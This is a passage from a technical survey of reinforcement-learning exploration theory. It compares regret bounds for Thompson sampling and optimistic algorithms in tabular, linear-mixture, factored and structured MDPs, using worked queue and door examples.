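The description of the prior also contains a discrepancy. The grid has widths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and so on up to 2.0 times the number of states, but the true width is 0.3. If this is not a misprint, the prior gave the true width zero probability, which violates the assumption behind Theorem 3, the version of Theorem 1 for finite sets. The posterior would then settle on the grid curve that best fits the data, and the agent would lose reward forever if that curve had a different best policy from the true one. Good results under these conditions would suggest that the method can tolerate a slightly wrong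 prior, but they would not test the theorem.

### Worst-case guarantees in tabular MDPs

Many results on Thompson sampling bound Bayesian regret, which is the average regret over true MDPs drawn from the agent's prior. Such a bound is weaker than one that holds for every MDP. With a uniform prior on 190 models, an average regret of 100 could mean a regret of 19,000 in one model and none in the others. With a continuous prior, a bound on the average doesn't limit the regret in any single model.

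For ordinary bandits with $K$ arms, one draw per arm is enough for Thompson sampling to have a worst-case regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). Such bounds have been harder to prove for MDPs. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, claimed a worst-case regret of order $D\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, for a variant of Thompson sampling in communicating MDPs. This would have removed UCRL2's extra factor of $\sqrt S$.

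The claim relied on a lemma about the error in the expected next-state value after $n$ visits to a pair. According to the lemma, this error exceeds $D\sqrt{2\log(1/\rho)/n}$ with probability at most $\rho$, even for the next-state values between 0 and $D$ that make it largest. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, checked the case of $S$ equally likely next states. For large $n$, the largest error is then on average

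$$D\sqrt{\frac{S-1}{2\pi n}},$$

which grows with $S$. With 101 next states, the average is $4.0\,D/\sqrt n$. The lemma would allow the error to exceed $2.4\,D/\sqrt n$ only one time in twenty. Zhang and Ji gave a counterexample too, and concluded that the algorithm may not reach the claimed bound.

The later journal version, Agrawal and Jia (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound of order

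$$DS\sqrt{AT}$$

once $T$ exceeds the order of $S^4A^3$, again ignoring logarithms. That is the same order as UCRL2's.

The algorithm is also optimistic. At the start of each episode, it samples on the order of $S\log(SA/\rho)$ transition laws for every state-action pair from a deliberately widened posterior, where $\rho$ is the error probability. It then lets the agent choose the most favourable law for each pair, as in UCRL2's large MDP. Because the choice is among finitely many laws, any standard planning method can solve the resulting MDP. Agrawal and Jia see this as an advantage over extended value iteration. They do not know whether the extra samples are necessary or only make the proof work.

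For pairs with few visits, the algorithm doesn't use the posterior at all. It lowers the observed frequencies by a margin of error and gives the freed probability to one next state chosen at random. With so many draws, one of them will probably pick the most valuable state, which has much the same effect as UCRL2's inner step. The threshold for "few" is

$$\sqrt{\frac{TS}{A}}+8640\,S^4\log\frac T\rho.$$

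With 10 states, 2 actions and the largest $\rho$ that the theorem allows, a run shorter than about 2.5 billion steps never uses the posterior. Agrawal and Jia suspect that a better analysis could remove this rule and reduce the constants. The current theorem covers a randomized algorithm related to UCRL2 and gives no evidence that drawing a single model is better than optimism.

*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the best possible worst-case rate. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) addresses the best rate for each individual MDP when the environment restarts regularly. Even a tight worst-case bound for tabular MDPs does not measure how well an agent uses a shared parameter.

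### Newer results for structured models

Recent work on structured models often replaces the short list of parameters with a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. An observation in one state then changes the agent's beliefs about nearby states too, with less effect on those further away. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) studies this approach for tasks of fixed length.

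*Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) bounds the average regret per period by a constant plus a term that shrinks as $1/T$. Because of the constant, the bound allows total regret to grow in proportion to $T$. Choosing a better set of functions for the agent to consider can reduce the regret. This choice matters for much the same reason as it does on the queue's grid, where the best available curve may not be good enough.

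*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves a regret bound that grows more slowly than $T$ even when the state space is unbounded. Chowdhury and Gopalan proved Bayesian regret bounds for the same setting in 2019, and Fan and Ming proved them in 2021 for dynamics that are linear in known features. The 2026 paper also cites worst-case bounds for a related class, in which one fixed function of limited complexity governs the dynamics. Those bounds are for optimistic algorithms that Kakade and colleagues and Curi and colleagues published in 2020.

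## Can an optimistic algorithm put its confidence interval on the shared parameters instead?

In the queue whose only unknown is the arrival rate $\theta$, an optimistic agent can replace UCRL2's 102 transition intervals with a single interval for $\theta$. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to compute the interval from all the arrivals it has seen, at any queue length and under either service. The agent then finds the best policy for each $\theta$ in the interval (in practice, on a fine grid) and follows the policy for the $\theta$ that gives the highest average reward.

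Suppose the true arrival rate is 0.5, the service probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, and the rewards are those of Gopalan and Mannor's simulation. The best policy uses slow service for one or two packets and fast service for more, and it earns about 87 per step. A higher arrival rate brings more packets to serve, so the reward the agent can earn rises with the rate until fast service can hardly keep up. The agent therefore plans for a rate that is too high and switches to fast service too early.

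Even so, the agent learns quickly. While the upper end of its interval is above about 0.74, it always uses fast service and loses 3.4 units of reward per step. Between 0.74 and 0.555, it uses slow service only for a single packet and loses 0.3 per step. Below 0.555, it follows the best policy. If the interval is as cautious as UCRL2's, the agent reaches this point after about 13,000 steps. By this rough calculation, it loses about 5,300 units in total, which is what the best policy earns in 61 steps. In 13,000 steps, UCRL2 could visit at most five of its 102 state-action pairs often enough for their transition intervals to rule anything out. It would need far fewer visits if it knew which transitions were possible.

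### Known laws with unknown weights

The queue is easy to learn in this way because its transition law is a mixture of two known laws. Consider slow service at a middle length. If a packet arrives, the queue grows with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays the same length. If none arrives, it shrinks with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays the same length. The true law is $\theta$ times the first law plus $1-\theta$ times the second.

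A linear mixture MDP has $d$ known laws $P_i$ and unknown weights $\theta_i$:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\theta_i\,P_i(s'\mid s,a).$$

The queue has $d=2$, and only one of its weights is free because they add up to 1. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) points out that large networks of queues with unknown arrival and processing rates come close to this form when the time steps are short, because two events then rarely happen in the same step.

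The simulated queue of Gopalan and Mannor does not have this form, because its arrival rate depends on the centre and width of a bell curve. But each of the 190 curves on their grid gives a known transition law, so every model on the grid is a linear mixture with $d=190$. A tabular MDP is also a linear mixture, with a separate weight for each of its $S^2A$ transition probabilities. The class therefore includes MDPs whose state-action pairs share no parameters, and a small $d$ means that the pairs have a lot in common.

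### Predicting values instead of next states

Ayoub and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL-VTR, works in environments that restart every $H$ steps. The last three letters stand for value-targeted regression. The agent judges a model by how well it predicts the value of the next state, not the next state itself. With a linear mixture, each episode goes as follows:

1. From the current confidence set, choose the weights whose best policy promises the most reward. Compute the value $V$ of every state under that model, for each number of remaining steps.
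2. Follow that policy. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, record $V(s')$.
3. Compute the expected next-state value under each known law, $x_i=\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. The weights $\theta$ then predict $\theta\cdot x=\sum_i\theta_ix_i$.
4. Use least squares to find the weights $\hat\theta$ that best predict all the recorded values.
5. Keep every $\theta$ whose predictions are close enough to those of $\hat\theta$, that is,

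$$\sum_{\text{past transitions}}\big((\theta-\hat\theta)\cdot x\big)^2\le\beta.$$

The set in step 5 is an ellipsoid. It is narrow in directions with a lot of data, and it leaves out the corners of the box that UCRL2 would use.

Suppose that lengths 2, 3 and 4 currently have values 7, 9 and 10, and the agent uses slow service at length 3. The expected next value is 9.7 if a packet arrives and 8.4 if none does, so the model predicts $8.4+1.3\,\theta$. If the queue grows to 4, the regression compares this prediction with 10. Under fast service the prediction would be $7.4+1.8\,\theta$. The regression for $\theta$ uses both slow and fast transitions, and each counts in proportion to the square of its coefficient on $\theta$. One fast step at this length therefore narrows the interval about as much as two slow ones.

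If all the possible next states had the same value, the coefficient would be zero and the agent would learn nothing from the transition. This is sensible if the values are right, but early in the run they come from a poor model. Ayoub and colleagues raise this worry themselves, and answer it with a regret bound of order

$$d\sqrt{H^3K}$$

after $K$ episodes, ignoring logarithms. It contains neither the number of states nor the number of actions. (Their abstract has the number of steps in place of $K$, which makes the bound look larger than the one they prove.) Their lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{dK}$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$.

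*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) covers the harder case where the weights may change between steps of an episode. In that case, its algorithm, UCRL-VTR+, improves on UCRL-VTR's regret by a factor of $\sqrt H$ when $d$ is at least $H$.

In Ayoub and colleagues' tests on RiverSwim chains of three to five states, UCRL-VTR had lower regret than an optimistic algorithm that estimates next-state frequencies. When they replaced optimism with occasional random actions, learning from value targets did worse than estimating frequencies. The problems were tabular and the agent knew of no shared parameters, so the results are evidence for combining value targets with optimism, but not for sharing parameters.

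### How the number of states leaves the bound

Wu, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs*, extended UCRL2 to linear mixtures. Their algorithm, UCRL2-VTR, has no restarts. It builds an ellipsoid from value targets and starts a new episode when the determinant of the matrix $\Lambda=\lambda I+\sum xx^\top$ has doubled, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. In the queue with one free weight, this means roughly that the information about $\theta$ has doubled. The simpler version of the algorithm has regret of order

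$$dD\sqrt T,$$

ignoring logarithms, whereas UCRL2's bound is $DS\sqrt{AT}$. For the queue with 51 states and 2 actions, $S\sqrt A$ is 72 and $d$ is 2, so the main term is 36 times smaller.

The number of states disappears from the bound when the proof adds up the losses from each step. In UCRL2's proof, the loss on a step is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ counts visits to one state-action pair, and the sum over $SA$ separate counts can reach order $\sqrt{SAT}$. In the one-parameter queue, every informative step adds to the same count, so the sum is about $2\sqrt T$. With $d$ weights, the loss is at most a multiple of the ellipsoid's width in the direction $x$, which is its radius times $\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}$. Each observation narrows the ellipsoid in the direction it tests, and there are only $d$ independent directions, so the values of $x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x$ add up to only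 about $d\log T$. Their square roots therefore add up to order $\sqrt{dT}$. Multiplying by the radius, which is of order $D\sqrt d$, gives $dD\sqrt T$.

A second version of UCRL2-VTR gives less weight to observations with a high estimated variance. Its regret is of order

$$D\sqrt{dT}+d\sqrt{DT}+Dd^{7/4}T^{1/4}.$$

Wu and colleagues summarize this as $d\sqrt{DT}$ and prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. But the summary holds only when $d\ge D$ and $T\ge D^2d^3$. In the queue with $\theta=0.5$, $D$ is at least 245 and $d$ is 2, so the first term is the largest and the second version improves the bound only by a factor of about $\sqrt2$.

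The diameter $D$ is also still a problem, because with $\theta=0.2$ it is around $10^{13}$, which makes a bound proportional to $D$ useless however few weights there are. The algorithm also needs an upper bound on $D$, but Wu and colleagues show that it can start with a small guess and double it whenever the computed values differ by more than the guess.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear Mixture MDPs of Bounded Span* (Chae, Hong and colleagues, 2024) replaced the diameter with the bias span $c$. Ambuj Tewari, a coauthor, had made the same replacement for tabular MDPs in REGAL. The paper's algorithm, UCLK-C, discounts rewards very slightly and caps each state's value at a fixed amount above the lowest value, as FOCUS does. It needs an upper bound on the span. Its regret is of order $d\sqrt{cT}$, which matches the paper's lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In the queue,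 each packet served earns 200, so 50 extra packets can add at most 10,000 to future reward. The span is therefore below 100 once rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, including when $\theta=0.2$.

### The price of planning with shared parameters

Extended value iteration relies on choosing the transition distribution for each state-action pair independently, which the agent cannot do if all pairs must share one $\theta$. The agent can instead solve the MDP for each of 100 values of $\theta$ if there is only one unknown parameter, but a grid with 100 values for each of ten parameters would have $100^{10}$ points.

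No method is likely to be fast in every case. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) studies whether some policy and some parameter values reach a target state with at least a given probability, in MDPs whose transition probabilities are polynomials in shared parameters. Deciding this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a root, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. With a fixed number of parameters, the problem is in NP. It becomes a problem about average reward if the process stays in the target state forever once it arrives, with reward 1 there and 0 elsewhere. However, such an MDP need not be weakly communicating, so the result does not settle the complexity of planning in the MDPs that the regret bounds cover.

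UCRL2-VTR avoids the difficulty by not requiring every state-action pair to use the same weights. It keeps one ellipsoid for the shared weights, but its extended value iteration picks the most favourable weights in that ellipsoid separately for each pair. Once the interval for $\theta$ has narrowed to between 0.37 and 0.63, the optimistic model can use 0.63 at short lengths, where another packet is a net benefit, and 0.37 at very long ones, where it may be a net loss. A real queue of this kind has the same $\theta$ at every length. The bound of $dD\sqrt T$ still holds, because both values come from an interval that narrows with data from all pairs. The agent can therefore avoid the factor $S$ by pooling its data, even if it picks weights for each pair separately.

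Choosing weights for one pair can still be difficult, because not every point in the ellipsoid gives valid probabilities. In the queue, the weights only have to be nonnegative and add up to 1. For general features, *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (Moulin and Neu, 2023) says that valid probabilities are "practically impossible to enforce" without strong assumptions, even in one state at a time. Its algorithm, RAVI-UCB, uses the least-squares weights directly, although these may imply negative probabilities, and adds a bonus for each pair based on the ellipsoid's width. Ordinary value iteration might not converge with such a model, so RAVI-UCB changes its policy only a little at each update, and the errors average out. Its expected regret grows as $\sqrt T$ and does not depend on the number of states, but this guarantee is for discounted rewards and requires an action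 that resets the environment.

Linear MDPs are a related class in which the agent knows features of each state-action pair but not how they determine next-state probabilities. For average reward in this class, *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) reports the first efficient algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ and no strong assumptions. Earlier methods either required solving an intractable equation, had regret of order $T^{3/4}$, or assumed that every policy mixes quickly.

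Some other hardness results, for MDPs in which the optimal values rather than the transition laws are linear in known features, assumed a hypothesis that has since been refuted. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) derives an exponential lower bound on computation from the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for the logic problem 3-SAT. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) uses the same hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The proof was machine-checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The randomized hypothesis is also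 false, because it implies the original one. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a weaker result without assuming either hypothesis. It shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such MDPs in general unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly with one-sided error.

Even the efficient methods for linear mixtures may have to compute a value for every state. Dyagilev, Mannor and Shimkin's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Models* describes a system of $N$ queues, each with room for 100 customers, which has about $100^N$ states but only $2N$ unknown rates. With five queues, an agent that has only ten rates to learn may have to compute values for about ten billion states.

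### A finite list of candidates

Dyagilev and colleagues assume that the agent has a finite list of complete models, one of which is true. Their algorithm, PEL, adds up the log-likelihood of the data under each candidate. It drops a candidate that falls behind the leader by more than

$$\log\frac{3(n-1)}{\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates. At each step it picks the remaining candidate that promises the most reward from the current state and takes that candidate's best action.

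Suppose the candidates are the 19 arrival rates 0.05, 0.10, ..., 0.95, with $\delta=0.05$. The agent drops a candidate once the data are 1,080 times as likely under the best-fitting candidate. If the true rate is 0.5 and the agent uses slow service at middle lengths, it takes about 50 steps to drop 0.2 and about 2,400 to drop 0.45.

The guarantee is for discounted rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of steps on which the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum is at most of order

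$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6},$$

ignoring logarithms, for rewards between 0 and 1. The number of states and actions does not matter. The constants are large, though. For 190 candidates, $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and an allowed loss equivalent to 0.1 per step, the full bound is about $5\times10^{12}$ steps.

### Factored and smooth environments

In a factored MDP, the state consists of several variables, and each depends on only a few others. *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) gives the example of a production line in which each machine is affected only by its neighbours. The paper's algorithm, UCRL-Factored, keeps confidence intervals for each machine given the state of its neighbourhood. It therefore pools data about a machine from all states of the line in which that machine's neighbourhood is in the same state.

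With $m$ machines of $K$ states each, $J$ possible neighbourhood configurations and episodes of length $\tau$, the regret is at most

$$15\,m\tau\sqrt{JKT\log(12mJT/\delta)}.$$

Ten machines with four states each have about a million joint states. If each machine depends on three machines including itself and we ignore actions, $J$ is 64 and $m\sqrt{JK}$ is only 160. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) later reduced the bound. Planning time can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, even when the agent knows the MDP.

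If the state is a continuous quantity such as temperature, nearby states often behave similarly. Ortner and Ryabko (2013), in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ intervals and pool the data within each. Suppose that moving a distance $z$ changes the rewards and transition laws by at most $Lz$. Pooling then causes an error of up to $L/n$, which their algorithm adds to every confidence radius. Its regret is of order

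$$nc\sqrt{AT}+\frac{cLT}{n},$$

where $c$ is an upper bound on the span. More intervals reduce the pooling error but leave less data for each. The best $n$ is of order $T^{1/4}$, or about 32 intervals for a million steps, and the regret is of order $T^{3/4}$. With $k$ continuous variables the exponent is $(2k+1)/(2k+2)$, which is already 0.9 for four variables. Smoothness alone is therefore a much weaker form of sharing than a short list of weights. The algorithm also uses the same limit on the span as REGAL.C, and Ortner and Ryabko had no efficient way to compute its policy.

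### When one parameter is as hard to learn as a table

An MDP with few parameters can still be slow to learn. For example, 1,000 state-action pairs might all behave alike except one, with a single unknown parameter identifying the exception. Trying an ordinary pair rules out only that pair, so the agent may have to try almost all of them.

The eluder dimension measures this difference. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) adapted it from bandits. An input is independent of earlier inputs if two candidate functions can nearly agree on all the earlier ones and still differ noticeably on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs that are each independent of those before them. For a table it is at most the number of state-action pairs, and for functions linear in $d$ features it is of order $d$, up to logarithmic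 factors. In the example with one odd pair it is close to 1,000, although there is only one parameter. In the queue it is small, because two arrival rates that make similar predictions at one middle length make similar predictions everywhere.

Osband and Van Roy used the eluder dimension to bound the regret of Thompson sampling, averaged over the prior. Ayoub and colleagues then proved a worst-case bound for UCRL-VTR with general model families. If $d_E$ is the eluder dimension and $n$ models are enough to approximate the whole family closely, the regret is of order

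$$H\sqrt{d_E\,T\log n}.$$

Neither result makes planning easier. Osband and Van Roy say the optimistic version of their algorithm is intractable even for an agent that can solve any single MDP. Ayoub and colleagues also say optimistic planning is intractable in general.

### When the assumed family is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the true environment belongs to the family. If it doesn't, pooling can make the agent confident in a wrong model. For example, an optimistic agent might assume a constant arrival rate in Gopalan and Mannor's simulated queue, where the rate actually rises from 0.13 when the queue is empty to 0.95 when its length is 31.

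The agent first plans for a high arrival rate, so it uses fast service and keeps the queue short. It sees few arrivals when the queue is short, and its estimate settles near 0.15. For a constant rate of 0.15, the best policy uses slow service up to a length of about 8 and fast service beyond. This still keeps the queue short, so the agent keeps seeing a rate of about 0.15. By a rough calculation, it earns 29 per step, while the best policy for the true system lets the queue grow and earns 96. More data only narrow the interval around 0.15, and no rate in that interval makes a long queue attractive. UCRL2 does not assume that the rate is constant, so it would eventually find the better policy.

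An agent can protect itself against small errors by keeping the confidence set wide enough to allow for them, as Ortner and Ryabko's extra term $L/n$ does for pooling. Ayoub and colleagues note that a larger $\beta$ would extend their bounds to families that do not contain the true model, but leave the details to later work. But the agent has to know how large the error can be. Ortner and Ryabko give no guarantee for their algorithm when the assumed smoothness is wrong. They suggest trying several values of $L$ and comparing the rewards, which raises the regret from order $T^{3/4}$ to order $T^{4/5}$.

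Choosing the family from data can be much harder. *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles* (2019) studies mixtures whose weights depend on features of the state. If the agent knows the features, the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of states. The paper proves exponential lower bounds for the case where the agent has to pick the features from a large set of candidates, but an efficient algorithm exists under further assumptions.

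### Optimism with neural networks

A neural network shares its parameters across all states, so one observation can change its predictions everywhere. Nobody can search all plausible networks for the one that predicts the most reward, so recent methods use approximations.

In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) train a model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of reward and uncertainty, much as MBIE-EB adds a bonus to uncertain pairs. They prove that, under regularity assumptions, regret grows more slowly than $T$ for nonlinear dynamics, including in environments that never restart. The method also performed well in control tasks, including some with image inputs.

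Mete and colleagues revive Kumar and Becker's 1982 idea of favouring models that predict more reward, which lets them avoid estimating uncertainty. The agent uses its learned model to imagine sequences of states, and training then raises the probability of imagined transitions that turned out better than expected. This uses the same formula that trains the policy, but with the probability of the next state instead of the action. Mete and colleagues add this term to two existing systems, DreamerV3 and STORM.

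A guarantee based on estimated uncertainty requires that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bands. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls this assumption crucial, because the uncertainty of a poorly calibrated model does not provably guide exploration. The assumption holds for certain classes of smooth functions if the agent knows the class and a bound on the function's complexity. Neural networks do not satisfy it automatically, though their one-step predictions can be recalibrated against data.

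## Does optimism still explore badly when it uses the shared parameters?

Putting the confidence interval on the shared parameters lets an agent use information that its steps happen to produce. UCRL2 fails to use this information because it learns about each state-action pair separately. But the agent can still explore badly, because it may not seek information that it must give up reward to get.

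Suppose there are 100 doors. One of them gives a reward of 1 every time the agent opens it, and the others always give 0. Instead of opening a door, the agent can look at a map, which gives a reward of 0 and shows the right door. The agent knows all this. The only unknown parameter is the number of the right door, which is equally likely to be any of the 100.

An optimistic agent with a confidence set for this parameter uses its data perfectly. When a door gives no reward, the agent removes that door from the set. But it never looks at the map, because in every model in the set some door gives a reward of 1 and the map gives 0. So it opens an average of 49.5 wrong doors before it finds the right one, whereas it would lose 1 unit of reward by looking at the map.

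Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because it draws one of the remaining doors at random and opens it. Both methods plan as if a single model were certainly true. That would leave nothing to learn, so their plans don't account for the value of information. By contrast, UCRL2 would try the map along with everything else if it did not know the rewards, but it could not use what the map shows about the doors.

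With $n$ doors left, opening them one at a time loses an average of $(n-1)/2$ in reward, so in a long run the map is better only if more than three doors remain. An optimistic agent never compares this loss with the reward it would give up to use the map.

The example is a variant of one in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), where the revealing action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$ if door $\theta$ is the right one, so the reward identifies the door. The paper also gives an example in which the informative action has the same expected reward as opening one door. The agent may open several doors at once and receive the average of their rewards. With 128 doors, opening 64 together gives a reward of 1/64 half the time and halves the number of possible doors, so the agent can find the right one in seven steps and lose about 6 units of reward.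 An optimistic agent opens one door at a time, because only opening a single door can give a reward of 1, and loses 63.5 units on average.

### A bandit with three actions

An optimistic agent can also neglect an action it tries at first. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) prove this for linear bandits in *The End of Optimism?*. Each action is a known vector, and its mean reward is the inner product of that vector with an unknown vector $\theta$. The agent observes the mean reward plus normally distributed noise of variance 1. In their example, the true $\theta$ is $(1,0)$, and the actions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1-\varepsilon,\,b\varepsilon)$, with $b>1$ and very small $\varepsilon$.

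The first action is best, and the third is almost as good. If the second component of $\theta$ were slightly above $1/b$ instead of 0, the third action would be best. The first action gives no information about that component, so the agent has to try one of the others. For two normal distributions with variance 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is half the squared difference between their means, which gives:

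| Action | Mean reward | Loss per try | Divergence per try | Loss per unit of divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $1$ | $0$ | $0$ | none |
| $(0,1)$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1/(2b^2)$ | $2b^2$ |
| $(1-\varepsilon,\,b\varepsilon)$ | $1-\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^2/2$ | $2/\varepsilon$ |

A consistent algorithm has to collect a total divergence of about $\log T$. With $b=32$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, collecting it from the second action adds $2{,}048\log T$ to the regret, while collecting it from the third adds $200{,}000\log T$. Getting the information from the second action therefore adds the least regret, even though that action has the lowest reward.

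An optimistic agent soon stops trying the second action. Suppose the confidence set is an ellipse whose squared radius is $a\log T$. After about $4a\log T$ tries, the upper limit for the second action falls below 1, while the upper limit for the first stays at 1 or more as long as the set contains the truth. Lattimore and Szepesvári choose $b=8a$, so that settling the question with the second action would take $128a^2\log T$ tries. The optimal regret is then $128a^2\log T$, but the optimistic agent's is at least of order $(1/\varepsilon)\log T$, so the ratio of its regret to the optimal regret grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

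For $a=4$, which gives $b=32$, the agent makes at most about $16\log T$ of the $2{,}048\log T$ tries. By the same argument, its regret is at least $198{,}000\log T$, almost as much as if the second action did not exist. Lattimore and Szepesvári argue less formally that Thompson sampling fails too, because after on the order of $\log T$ tries the agent hardly ever draws a $\theta$ for which the second action is best.

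Lattimore and Szepesvári call both methods "fundamentally flawed", but their result is about very long runs. Over a million steps, the optimistic agent in this example loses at most about 230 units of reward, because choosing the third action by mistake loses only 0.00001. The supposedly optimal loss of $2{,}048\log T$ is already about 28,000 by then. The extra exploration reduces the total loss only after about 4.5 billion steps. Lattimore and Szepesvári acknowledge that both methods are close to optimal in the worst case, and they defend the asymptotic analysis as a first step towards guarantees for finite runs.

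The problem can also show up in simulations. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tested the case $b=2$ for different values of $\varepsilon$. LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, and Thompson sampling had much higher regret than the paper's own algorithms, which choose actions partly by how uncertain each action's estimated loss is.

### The least regret that rules out every confusing model

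The calculation for three actions is a small case of a general lower bound. The bound comes from minimizing the agent's regret while it collects a divergence of about $\log T$ from every confusing model. Boone and Maillard's constant $K(M)$ comes from the same kind of problem, but here the confusing models must belong to the family that the agent knows it is facing. Wagenmaker and Foster (2023), in *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making*, explain the minimum as the least regret with which someone who already knew the true model could certify which decision is best.

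Structure reduces the number of confusing models and can also change which actions are worth trying. Ok and colleagues showed that in a tabular MDP, the agent can rule out confusing models one state-action pair at a time. It therefore explores an action only to check whether that action is better than it looks. An optimistic agent explores for the same reason. With shared parameters, data from several pairs can count against the same confusing model, so trying an action that cannot be optimal may be the most efficient way to rule that model out.

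The bound goes back to a 1989 result by Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam for finite sets of parameters. In 1997, Burnetas and Katehakis gave a version for tabular MDPs with known rewards, and Graves and Lai treated infinite sets of parameters in controlled Markov chains. Russo and Van Roy, who did not discuss the tabular result, wrote that much of the recent literature seemed to have overlooked the rest of this work. Ok and colleagues extended the bound to ergodic MDPs with any known structure and unknown rewards. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) rederives the bound for structured bandits, but not Graves and Lai's general result.

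### Algorithms that aim at the bound

DEL ("directed exploration learning"), the algorithm of Ok and colleagues, estimates the MDP at every step and checks whether its visits are enough to rule out every confusing model for that estimate. If they are, DEL exploits. If not, it solves the minimization problem and picks an action that it has tried less often than the solution requires. It also tries every action occasionally to keep the estimates accurate. For any $\gamma>0$, DEL's regret is eventually at most $1+\gamma$ times the lower bound.

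The guarantee requires the minimization problem to have a unique solution that changes only slightly when the MDP changes slightly. It also requires the family to contain every MDP that is close enough to the true one and has no additional transitions. The one-parameter queue does not meet this second condition, because almost none of the nearby MDPs correspond to an arrival rate. The theorem about DEL therefore does not cover that queue, although the lower bound does.

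Boone's algorithm for communicating MDPs looks for the exploration policy that loses the least reward per unit of information. This turns the minimization problem into a search over policies, but the agent still has to consider every confusing model.

Solving the problem is easier for some bandits. *Asymptotically Optimal Strategies For Combinatorial Semi-Bandits in Polynomial Time* (2021) solves it efficiently when each action is a set of items and the agent sees the reward of every item in the set. *Multimodal Bandits* (2025) covers rewards with several peaks, using a method it calls "rather intricate". *Structure Adaptive Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits* (2020) saves computation by never solving the problem fully. In its experiments, regret stayed close to that of UCB, the standard optimistic bandit algorithm, for a period that depended on the bandit problem, and the structure helped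 only after that.

A slow start is partly unavoidable, because the lower bound leaves out the loss from finding out which actions are informative. Wagenmaker and Foster give an example that also fits the doors. Suppose the agent has 1,000 maps, of which one is genuine and the others show doors at random. Someone who knew which map was genuine could find the right door with a loss of 1. An agent that tests the maps in random order goes through about 500 false ones first, so it does better to ignore the maps and open doors. In Wagenmaker and Foster's version, which has noisy rewards, the constant in the lower bound does not depend on the number of false maps.

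For tabular MDPs that restart regularly, earlier guarantees had an extra term that grows with the number of policies. With 10 states, two actions and five steps per episode, there are $2^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$. As $T$ increases, the extra term grows only slightly more slowly than $\log T$, so the optimal term doesn't exceed it until $T$ is doubly exponential in the number of states.

Wagenmaker and Foster's algorithm, AE², divides its exploration between following the allocation that currently looks optimal and testing whether another would be better. This makes the extra term polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps per episode. The logarithm of $T$ must still exceed a polynomial in these numbers before the optimal term dominates. If that polynomial were equal to 100, $T$ would have to exceed $10^{43}$. Under some technical conditions, Wagenmaker and Foster prove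 that any algorithm that learns the optimal allocation must have a delay of this type.

### Weighing regret against information

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, does not solve the minimization problem. At each step the agent picks the distribution $\pi$ over actions with the lowest

$$\Psi(\pi)=\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the expected loss on this step and $g(\pi)$ is the expected information about which action is best. The agent measures information by the reduction in entropy, which is $\log n$ when $n$ actions are equally likely to be best.

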